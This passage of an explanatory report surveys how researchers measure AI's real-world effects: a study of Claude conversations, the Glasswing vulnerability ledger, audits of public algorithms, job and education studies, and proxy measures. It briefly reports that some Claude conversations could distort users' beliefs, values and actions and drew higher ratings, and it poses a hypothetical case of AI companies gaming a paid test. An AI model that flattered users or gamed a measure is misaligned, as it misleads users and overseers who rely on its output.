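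Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (roughly 1,150 in the sample), for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100 (710), and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000 (250). Milder forms appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Users tended to give these conversations better ratings than others, so a company that judged its chatbot by user ratings could miss the problem or make it worse.

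In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine the cause, which may have been a change in Claude, in who used it, or in who chose to leave a rating.

Transcripts don't show what the user did next, which is the central limitation of all such studies. If Claude drafts a message ending a relationship, the log contains the draft but doesn't show whether the user sent it. Occasionally somebody later told Claude that they had sent such a message and regretted it, but most people have no reason to report back. In its trial of personal advice, the UK AI Security Institute avoided this problem by asking the participants afterwards.

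### Software flaws found and fixed

Finding a security flaw in a program protects no one until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Language models have become very good at finding flaws. Their scores on CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

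Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used its Mythos models to search important software for flaws, and the company keeps a public ledger of those it has found in open-source projects. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is a critical review of this ledger by a security company. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown for 2 November:

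| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| All reported findings | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| – duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| – not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| – reported to maintainers | 4,866 |
| – marked fixed | 217 |

In the eight weeks before that date, Anthropic added 11,813 findings in total, and the number marked fixed rose by 15.

Human checking is the bottleneck. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had checked only about 6,000 by hand. It has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, so the checking falls to people who are often volunteers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine still needed a decision.

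The true number of repairs is almost certainly higher than 217. VulnCheck itself traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits the repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many repairs as usual. Many of the reports were also recent, so maintainers had little time to act on them.

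Repairs are still a proxy for the outcome that matters, which is fewer successful attacks. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that the discoveries matter less than Anthropic suggested. But the number would also be low if maintainers had repaired dangerous flaws before attackers found them.

Duplicates are more informative because if somebody else had already found a flaw, Anthropic's discovery may have changed nothing. To estimate the project's effect, researchers would have to compare successful attacks on software that Anthropic had scanned with those on similar software that it hadn't.

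### Audits that start from what happened to people

Outside auditors can use institutional records to check a system's scores against later events. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe several such audits by their organisation, Eticas. One examined a national system in Latin America that scores 3.9 million children each month, using 280 pieces of information about them and their families. Local childhood offices receive alerts about the 5% with the highest scores.

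The developers reported an accuracy measure of 0.94, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a child whom the authorities later separated from her family than to a child whom they did not. Separations are rare, though, at about 3 per 1,000 children, and the system detected only 73% of them at the alert threshold. Out of 100,000 children, it would flag 5,000, of whom about 219 would later be separated, and it would miss another 81 who would also be separated.

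Separation was a poor proxy. The system was meant to find children whose rights were at risk. The developers tested five possible measures of this and chose separation because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious abuse without the authorities removing them, and the records don't identify those children. The system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although the developers had left that age group out of its training data.

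In Brazil, Eticas audited Robot Laura, which warns hospital staff when a patient's condition may be getting worse. The auditors compared its predictions with the outcomes recorded in 2,874 hospital records. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the predicted outcome followed 68% of alerts for men but only 39% for women. The system also missed a larger share of cases among women in that age group. A single accuracy figure for all patients would not have shown either difference.

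These comparisons can mislead because people act on the predictions. If an alert brings a doctor who saves the patient, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records because the predicted harm didn't happen. Such an audit can find groups that a system serves badly, but without a comparison group it can't show whether the system makes patients better off.

For this analysis, the auditors needed each person's score, the threshold for action and what happened afterwards. They also needed personal characteristics that the system may not use. The developers of the child-welfare system had deliberately left out whether a child was indigenous, yet indigenous children still received higher risk scores on average. Nobody could have detected this difference without learning from another source which children were indigenous.

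Such access usually depends on the organisation that runs or pays for the system. Eticas delivered its child-welfare report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Amnesty International couldn't get access to a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links people's records, and published its method and human rights findings instead of an audit. In Buenos Aires, access required a lawsuit. The law allowed the city to use its facial recognition system only to find fugitives, but court-appointed experts found that the city had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list.

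## Effects on schools, workplaces and the economy: administrative data and surveys

Schools, employers and tax offices record outcomes that a chatbot's logs don't include, such as who graduated, who had a job and what they earned. These *administrative records* often cover whole populations for years. Nobody assigned AI at random to the people in them, so researchers have to find a fair comparison group afterwards. Economists call these studies *quasi-experiments*.

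### Two ways to compare without randomising

*Difference-in-differences* compares how much two groups changed over the same period. Suppose every school in one town adopts the algebra chatbot and no school in the next town does:

| | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town with the chatbot | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| Town without it | 60% | 65% | +5 points |

The second town gained 5 points without the chatbot, perhaps because the exam was easier that year. Subtracting this from the first town's gain of 12 points gives an estimated effect of 7 points. Looking only at the first town would suggest an effect of 12 points, and comparing only the final pass rates would suggest that the chatbot did harm, because the first town's rate was 62% and the second's was 65%.

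This assumes that the two towns would have improved equally without the chatbot, an assumption economists call *parallel trends*. Nobody can check this directly, but researchers can compare how the two towns changed in earlier years. If the first town had already been gaining 4 points a year on the second, the chatbot would probably account for only 3 of the 7 points.

The other common design uses a cut-off, and its technical name is *regression discontinuity*. Suppose a school gives the chatbot only to pupils who scored below 50 in an entrance test:

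| Entrance score | Has the chatbot | Later pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 48 | Yes | 40% |
| 48 or 49 | Yes | 58% |
| 50 or 51 | No | 52% |
| Above 51 | No | 80% |

Pupils with the chatbot do much worse overall because the school gave it to the weakest pupils. But one lucky guess could have moved a pupil from 49 to 50, so the two middle groups should be nearly alike in everything except the chatbot. Of these two groups, the one with the chatbot has a pass rate 6 points higher. Pass rates also rise gradually with the entrance score, so researchers usually fit a line to the results on each side of the cut-off and measure the jump between the lines at that point.

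The estimate applies only to pupils who scored near 50, and there may be few of them. The design fails if teachers adjust scores to put particular pupils below the cut-off, or if the same cut-off also determines who gets extra lessons.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System for its public schools. The system used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil, such as test scores, attendance and family income, to predict whether the pupil would finish high school on time, and labelled each one low, moderate or high risk. *Of Needles and Haystacks*, a 2015 paper on the system's design, calls its predictions "highly accurate", which is a judgement about the system's outputs.

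Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the predictions with the actual outcomes of about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. The system therefore ranked pupils well, but it overestimated the dropout risk of nearly everyone, most strongly for white pupils. Among pupils with an 80% chance of graduating, it gave white pupils a score of about 0.35 and non-white pupils about 0.6. A school that helped pupils with the lowest scores first would have put white pupils ahead of non-white pupils at equal risk.

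Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped anyone by comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-off. The system added a small margin, nearly always 0.03, to each pupil's predicted chance of graduating, and labelled the pupil high risk if the total was below 0.785. Pupils this close to the cut-off were nearly identical, but the state advised schools to attend to the high-risk group first.

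| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| From moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |
| From low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |

Neither effect is statistically significant, so the study found little evidence that flagging pupils changed how many graduated. The data are compatible with no effect, but also with a very valuable one, since five points is about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The design also measures only the effect of a stronger label on borderline pupils, so it can't show what the whole system did for those at the greatest risk.

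Perdomo and colleagues describe an earlier randomised trial of a similar system, which covered 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states. After a year, slightly fewer pupils were chronically absent in the schools that had the system, but it had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades.

An accurate warning helps a pupil only if somebody acts on it and the action works:

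extra graduates = flagged pupils who would otherwise drop out × share who get help × share of those for whom the help works

Suppose a school's model flags 100 pupils, 30 of whom would drop out without help. If 15 of those 30 get help and it prevents one in five from dropping out, the school gains 3 graduates. A better model that flagged 36 future dropouts would raise the gain to 3.6 if half of them still got help. Keeping the original model and helping everyone it flags would raise the gain to 6, while doing nothing with the list would produce no gain, however good the model is.

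Wisconsin gave schools no set instructions on what to do about high-risk pupils, and nobody systematically recorded what help they received, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). We therefore can't tell whether schools did little with the warnings or tried things that didn't work.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed predictions about individuals. They built one model with all the available data and another that used only a pupil's school and district. Of the 11% of pupils rated most at risk by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% rated most at risk by the simpler model. Many pupils in both groups did not graduate on time, so a programme that raised each pupil's chance of doing so by 5 percentage points would produce about as many extra graduates in either group.

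This argument assumes that help works equally well for both groups. The simpler model would also miss struggling pupils in good schools. But it is a more demanding baseline than having no system, and the expensive predictions may not beat it. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts, and officials could have identified those schools without machine learning.

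### Few causal studies in education

Wisconsin's system was a conventional statistical model rather than generative AI, which produces text and images. Researchers at Stanford University keep a repository of generative AI studies relevant to schools, which held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026. In a review published in November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted only 52, about 3%, that provided strong evidence of cause and effect.

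Many of the other papers did not try to measure an effect, but a good number tried and fell short. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments. A language model screened the papers and passed 97 to human reviewers, who accepted 32. The 3% figure is only a rough estimate for the whole field, because the model may have rejected some good studies and the repository consists mostly of preprints.

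The 52 studies suggest that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when it does the work for them, though neither use helps consistently. Most of the newer studies took place in universities, and only five of those on tools for students took place in American schools. In some American studies, students still did better three days to a week later. None of the research yet shows whether gains last much longer.

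One study that Walker and colleagues describe compared text problems with graph problems on a mathematics website. Students can easily paste a text problem into ChatGPT, but a problem based on a graph takes more effort. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising text problems than graph problems, and in supervised tests they did worse on text problems relative to graph problems. A general decline in mathematics would have affected both kinds. The researchers didn't observe anyone using ChatGPT, but it is hard to think of another change that would have affected only the problems that were easy to paste.

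### Jobs and pay in Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links survey answers from 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records of their pay. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI could affect strongly, including marketing and software development. The records run to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

Workers who used chatbots earned more than those who didn't, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups' pay changed. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out an average earnings effect of more than 2%. They also found no effect at workplaces that adopted chatbots.

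The main change was that chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have moved to a different occupation, often IT support or clerical work. Pay for those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than for other Danish workers, but too few moved to affect the average. People usually change occupation for better pay, so chatbots may not have caused the faster growth.

### Young workers in the United States

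In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by *AI exposure*, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up. In a safety record, "exposure" instead means the miles driven or patients seen.

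Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after November 2022, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, employment in them would be 110% of its old level instead of 89%:

shortfall = 1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%

The shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and has grown since. It comes from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%, so the study found no sign of widespread job losses.

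The fall was concentrated in occupations where, judging by conversations with Anthropic's Claude, people mostly use AI to do a task for them. That pattern supports AI as a cause, as does the gap's continued growth long after interest rates peaked. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal, and their own checks support that caution.

Parallel trends did not hold before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. A reversal of the pandemic rise would explain roughly 13 points of that fall, but not the other 17.

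Occupations more exposed to AI also employ more graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 points to 9 and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. It is unclear which figure better measures AI's effect. If the pandemic damaged the education of recent graduates, the 18-point gap is partly due to that damage rather than to AI. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people acquire at university, the 9-point gap leaves out part of AI's effect.

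The most serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind by 13 points in ADP's records but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, and the confidence interval for the survey estimate includes zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. Some young people may also have found work at firms outside ADP's sample, which contains few small businesses.

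Government records show a similar pattern by industry. In *You’re (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most exposed combinations of industry and state in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Changes in monetary policy might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

Other researchers blame AI less. Lambert and Schindler attribute much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring to remote work, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result in ADP's data. Higher Ed Dive reports that economists writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis linked about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. The Brookings review *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and says it is too early to claim that AI has harmed particular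 groups of workers.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The Danish and American results look contradictory, but the studies compared different people and measured different things:

| | Denmark | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Chatbot users and adopting workplaces with others | More exposed occupations with less exposed ones |
| Main measure | Earnings and hours | Number of people employed |
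| Ages | All workers in 11 occupations | Separate results by age, with a gap at 22 to 25 |
| Last data | December 2024 | June 2026 |
| Result | No detectable effect | A 19% shortfall for the youngest |

They largely agree on pay, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little change in base salaries. They also agree that the average worker had lost little. They disagree about young people whom firms didn't hire. Comparing employed chatbot users with employed non-users can't detect any effect on hiring, because it leaves out the people who weren't hired.

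The Danish comparison of workplaces could have detected a decline in early-career jobs caused by firms' adoption of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that these jobs have declined in exposed occupations, but conclude that adoption did not drive the decline. Something else may have reduced those jobs at the same time. Firms without AI may also have cut hiring, because they expected to adopt it soon or were losing business to rivals that had. AI would then have affected both groups of firms, and the difference between them would understate its effect.

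The Danish data also end before the much stronger AI agents of 2025 and 2026 appeared. This timing can't fully explain the disagreement, because the gap in ADP's records was already 13 points by 2024. The national American survey for the same years is closer to the Danish result, so part of the disagreement is between two sources of American data.

### What surveys can and can't measure

Administrative records rarely show who used AI or for what. Humlum and Vestergaard needed a survey to learn that 43% of workers in the 11 occupations had employers who encouraged chatbots and only 6% had employers who banned them. Surveys can also identify new kinds of work that payroll records don't show, such as checking AI-written text for legal errors. Surveys are much less reliable for determining whether AI caused an improvement.

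The Danish study is one of the few to compare what workers reported with their records. Nearly one in five chatbot users in workplaces that strongly supported the tools said they saved more than an hour on days when they used one. Even among people who reported saving that much time, there was no detectable change in pay or recorded hours.

These workers may still have been right about the time they saved. In the survey, 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other work tasks. An employer may benefit from that without paying more, and the records don't measure how much each person produced. The comparison therefore shows only that reported time savings are a poor guide to pay and hours. METR's experiment gives better, more direct evidence on whether people can judge their own speed. The developers who took part believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

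Students' reports can mislead in a similar way. Walker and colleagues describe studies in the United States and Germany in which undergraduates found their work easier or more pleasant with AI but learned no more than others.

Estimates of the financial return on AI rest largely on surveys of executives, according to *CIRCLE*, which argues that these surveys are more likely to capture expectations and messages to investors or competitors than realised changes. Executives are further from the work than the staff who do it, and many have a reason to report success, such as having approved a costly AI project. Even those who answer honestly may not know what costs and sales would have been without the project.

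Such answers are hard to interpret, as shown by a 2026 Strada Institute for the Future of Work survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruitment managers. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% reported more entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% reported less, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). The article concludes that AI is increasing entry-level hiring more than reducing it.

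The figures don't support that conclusion because they count employers, not jobs. If 46 small firms each hired one more person and 13 large ones each hired ten fewer, total hiring would fall by 84. They also don't show how many people these employers would have hired without AI. The survey and ADP's records can therefore both be correct, even though one suggests growth and the other a decline.

### National productivity

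*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), uses data on AI usage to value the time people currently save at $2.7 trillion, or 3.4% of GDP. This is an estimate of what the saved hours would cost in wages. The saved hours add that much to output only if people use them to produce something of equal value.

National statistics measure output per hour more directly, but they can't show how much AI contributed, because there is no identical economy without AI to compare. If American output per hour rose by 2% in a year, it might have risen by 1.9% or by 1% without AI. Even a useful technology's effect could be hard to detect. If AI saved a fifth of workers 5% of their time, it would free 1% of all hours. If all of that time went into extra output over three years, it would add about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth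 in output per hour, which normal fluctuations could easily hide. Humlum and Vestergaard compare the present with 1987, when the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity figures.

Part of AI's effect on the economy doesn't depend on anyone using it. Spending on building data centres, except on imported equipment, adds to a country's GDP even if the data centres prove useless. A rise in GDP during a construction boom is therefore weak evidence that AI has made workers more productive.

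Comparing industries or regions that adopted AI at different times could separate its effect from nationwide changes. But the industries that adopt first may already have been growing faster, and they may take customers and staff from the others. Economists would also need reliable figures on who uses AI and how much, which national productivity statistics don't contain.

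## Using early measures to predict later outcomes

People usually have to make decisions about an AI system before anyone knows its outcomes. A school renews the algebra chatbot's licence every summer, but finds out only years later whether its former pupils can still use algebra. A developer may have only days to decide whether to release a new version. Both will rely on some proxy, such as a test score, because otherwise they would have to decide without evidence.

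A proxy can predict an outcome well and still mislead. In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, and more than twice as many patients died on the drugs. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) calls medicine's record with surrogate measures "a notorious history of failures". Many drugs that American regulators approved early based on a surrogate never gained full approval once trials measured clinical results.

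AI may supply new proxies of this kind. Models can detect signs of structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers could compare a model's predictions before and after treatment instead of waiting to see whether patients fall seriously ill. They would still have to check that a treatment that improves the prediction also improves the heart's condition.

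### When a proxy is enough

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a proxy. Once researchers know a person's result on the proxy, knowing whether she had the treatment should not change their prediction of her outcome. Let T be 1 for people who had the AI system and 0 for people who didn't, S the proxy and Y the outcome:

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

An invented school shows how a proxy can fail this test. The proxy is the homework mark, and the outcome is the mark in an exam that pupils sit a year later without AI. In this school, the average exam mark follows a simple rule:

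exam mark = 20 + 0.4 × homework mark + 3 × weekly hours of unaided practice

The chatbot raises homework marks, but pupils who use it practise less on their own:

| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Homework mark | 60 | 80 |
| Unaided practice per week | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| Exam mark | 59 | 55 |

Judging by homework alone, the school would expect the exam mark to rise by 8 points (0.4 × 20). It falls by 4, because the lost practice lowers it by 12. Homework marks still predict exam marks within each group, so a teacher who checked only the correlation would miss the problem. Applying Prentice's criterion reveals it, because pupils with a homework mark of 70 average 63 in the exam without the chatbot and 51 with it.

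Statisticians call this reversal the *surrogate paradox*. Something similar happened in the Turkish trial of GPT-4, where pupils given the ordinary chatbot did much better than the control group on practice problems but worse on the exam.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the criterion can also fail when the proxy carries the whole effect, if some unmeasured factor affects both the proxy and the outcome. Suppose motivated pupils get better marks in homework and in exams. Without the chatbot, a homework mark of 80 usually belongs to a motivated pupil. With it, less motivated pupils get 80 too, but they will do worse in the exam than the old records predict, so the school would overestimate the chatbot's benefit. Either kind of failure might help explain why AI Consult improved clinicians' notes without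 a detectable benefit to patients, although that trial may have been too small to detect one.

### Combining several early measures

Measuring practice hours as well as homework would have revealed the problem in the invented school. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several early measures into one prediction of the later outcome. The method needs two datasets. The first comes from an experiment that recorded who had the treatment and the early measures, but ended before the outcome. The second comes from older records that contain the early measures and the outcome, but not the treatment.

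1. In the older records, researchers fit a model that predicts the outcome Y from the early measures S and background characteristics X, such as age. This prediction, E[Y | S, X], is the *surrogate index*.
2. They calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. They subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's average.

Suppose an AI tutor raises mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a graduation rate 0.4 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 0.3 percentage points higher. The estimated effect on the graduation rate is 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

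This estimate is correct only under three assumptions:

- The two groups in the experiment are comparable, which randomisation takes care of.
- The early measures together satisfy Prentice's criterion, so the tutor has no other path to graduation.
- The early measures predict the outcome equally well in the experiment and in the older records.

The last assumption is especially doubtful for AI. If the older records come from pupils who wrote their own essays, a mark earned with a chatbot's help may predict graduation much less well. The second assumption can't be tested with the method's data, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tries to extend the method to cases with unmeasured factors such as motivation.

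Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job training programme in four parts of California. They set aside the long-term results for Riverside and used data from the other three places to learn how early results relate to later ones. They then predicted Riverside's long-term results from its early employment, earnings and benefit records. Six quarters of data were enough to get close to the effect measured over nine years. For employment, the standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) was 35% smaller than with the long-term data. They propose that researchers build a library of indices that have passed such tests. A library for AI tutors would require trials that follow pupils for years, and developers would replace the tutors several times before the results came in.

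The early measures also have to cover the right period. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to estimate the effect of an eight-week discount on later revenue. An index based on the first month gave a different estimate from indexes based on longer periods, probably because customers had not yet faced the price rise at the end of the discount. Measuring a tutor's effect while pupils still have the tutor could mislead in the same way.

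### Checking proxies against past decisions

Large online companies have unusually good evidence on proxies because each runs tens of thousands of experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom agreed that an effect rarely changes direction between the short and the long run. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

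The exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks but more after three months.

The experts found it hard to improve on the simplest proxy, an early measurement of the same quantity the company cares about later. For the head teacher, this favours a short algebra test, taken without the chatbot after three weeks, over a count of completed homework. The Netflix figure gives less support to using AI benchmarks as proxies, because it compares two measurements of what people did, six weeks apart, while a benchmark measures what a model wrote.

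A developer that keeps changing its product needs to know whether the changes that raise its output test score most also help users most. Schultzberg (2026) calls this relationship *trial-level surrogacy* in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* and proves that it can hold when Prentice's criterion fails, and vice versa. To check it, a developer needs a record of past changes, including each change's effect on the output test and its effect in an experiment with real users.

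In his main illustration, a company has such a record for 200 changes to a customer-service agent. The effects on the test explain 60% of the variation in the effects on customers. Random error in both measurements hides much of this relationship, so the company would observe only

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

where 0.8 and 0.5 are the shares of the observed variation that are real for the test and for the experiments. A weak correlation can therefore come from noisy data as well as from a poor proxy, and Schultzberg shows how to correct for the noise.

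If the company accepts a 10% risk of releasing a change that doesn't help customers, it can release any change that raises the test score by at least 2.94 percentage points and drop any that lowers it by at least 3.02. These rules settle only 20% of changes, so even with a fairly good proxy, the other 80% still need an experiment.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 real experiments with headlines from the website Upworthy. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the number of people who clicked. After correction for noise, the ratings explained about 2% of the variation in clicks, so the method sent every headline to an experiment. Because clarity and clicks are different things, this tests whether the method can detect a poor proxy, not whether model graders work in general.

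A biased model grader can reverse a result. If it recognises 87% of good replies from the new version but 90% of those from the old one, a real improvement of 2 points can look like a loss of 0.25 points. Replacing the users with a language model doesn't remove the need for these checks. Experiments on simulated people give correct results "only by assumption", according to *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026).

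### When people are rewarded for the measure

Even a valid proxy can stop working once somebody has a reason to raise it. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when policymakers use it for control, an observation now known as *Goodhart's law*. In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed the related *Campbell's law*, that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt the number and distort the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a company in Texarkana that was paid according to pupils' test results and taught the pupils the answers to test questions.

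An early measure can become a worse predictor of a later outcome once companies are paid to improve it. Suppose that a gain of 10 points on an unaided algebra test has always been followed by a gain of 5 points on an exam two years later. A ministry then starts paying AI companies for gains on the test. The companies find that drilling pupils in the test's format is cheaper than teaching algebra, and soon half of every gain comes from drilling, which doesn't raise scores on the later exam. A gain of 10 points on the test now predicts a gain of only 2.5 points on the exam.

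Developers face the same problem when they train a model to earn high user ratings. Users may prefer conversations that could distort their beliefs, as Anthropic found in a study of Claude.

A company may not notice when its proxy stops predicting outcomes for users. Schultzberg points out that once a developer releases changes based on an output test, it no longer runs experiments on those changes, and its remaining experiments may not reveal the problem. He proposes running experiments on a random sample of the changes that would otherwise be released on the test alone. This delays some good releases but is the only direct check on those release decisions.

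Paying for outcomes instead of proxies doesn't solve the problem, because people can choose cases that were going to turn out well. Imagine an AI job-coaching service with room for 50 people, which receives a fee for each client who finds work:

| Clients chosen | Would find work anyway | Find work with coaching | Jobs due to the coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 recent graduates | 40 | 41 | 1 |
| 50 long-term unemployed people | 10 | 20 | 10 |

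Coaching the graduates earns the service twice as much as the alternative, though it does only a tenth as much good. Surgeons have responded to a similar incentive. Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that after New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass surgery, the surgery shifted towards healthier patients, and sicker patients had worse outcomes.

Evaluators have several remedies, each with a cost:

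| Way of gaming the measure | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy cases | Adjust results for the difficulty of each case | Requires detailed data, and providers may exaggerate the difficulty |
| Choosing easy cases | Assign clients at random | Clients can't go to the service that suits them best |
| Dropping people who are doing badly | Count everyone who started | Tracing people who left is slow and expensive |
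| Training for a known test | Keep some questions secret and replace them often | Outsiders can't check the test, and years are harder to compare |
| Neglecting whatever nobody measures | Use several measures | More work, and disputes over how to weigh them |
| Reporting false results | Have outsiders audit a random sample | Fees, and access to private records |

A smaller reward also weakens the temptation to cheat, but it weakens the incentive to do good work as well.

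### From a worry about over-reliance to a number

Three projects from 2026 try to connect tests of AI systems with effects on people. *CIRCLE* describes a process whose six stages spell its name, and follows one example through all of them, a school that is considering a chatbot:

1. *Contextualize.* School leaders, teachers and the community describe their concerns. They worry that teachers and pupils will leave judgements to the chatbot that they should make themselves, which the evaluators label "over-reliance".
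2. *Identify.* The evaluators decide what over-reliance would look like in practice, such as teachers checking material less carefully, and choose methods that could detect it.
3. *Represent.* Teachers from different schools and with different levels of experience try the chatbot, while automated tests run alongside.
4. *Compare.* The evaluators measure how often teachers check AI-written quizzes against the required learning goals. They examine this together with pupils' quiz results and transcripts of the chatbot's conversations.
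5. *Learn.* They discuss the findings with the school in plain language, so that teachers can change how they use the chatbot.
6. *Extend.* The school continues to monitor use and learning, and revises the measures as conditions change.

A school could collect the resulting number. But how often teachers check quizzes is a process measure, and its link to learning is an assumption. A teacher who has found no mistakes in 100 quizzes may reasonably check fewer of the next 100. If the school district rewarded frequent checking, teachers could open each quiz and approve it without reading it. To validate the measure, researchers would have to show that pupils learn less when teachers check less. The example is hypothetical, and *CIRCLE* reports no trial of the process.

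*Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* develops the first stage in more detail. Its example is a publicly owned railway that uses AI to rank applicants for operations controller. A "context brief", drawn from interviews and documents, lists the people affected, the points at which they make decisions, and the ways the system could influence them. For instance, recruiters short of time might accept the top-ranked candidates by default, or read the chatbot's summary before the application and let it shape their view of the candidate. The brief therefore includes questions about how often recruiters overrule the ranking and which document they read first.

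This could help with the surrogate paradox, because it makes evaluators look for second paths before they choose a measure. An evaluator who had asked teachers how a homework chatbot might do harm would probably have heard about lost practice. However, the railway is also invented, and the paper leaves trials in real organisations to future work.

### A shared laboratory for AI in use

Both papers come from the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, so neither is independent support for the other. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, FRAME proposes a "testing sandbox" where large panels of people would use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and report what they did with the replies, including when they ignored them or gave up. Scripted programs would run the same tasks without people. A transport company could compare the two sets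 of results to find out which steps in rerouting passengers still need a human dispatcher.

A "metrics hub" would turn the results into six groups of indicators, covering who uses a system, how it fits into their tasks, how well it works for different groups, early signs of harm, value to the organisation, and wider effects on society. Organisations would pay to have systems tested, but FRAME says sponsors would not control the methods or what it publishes.

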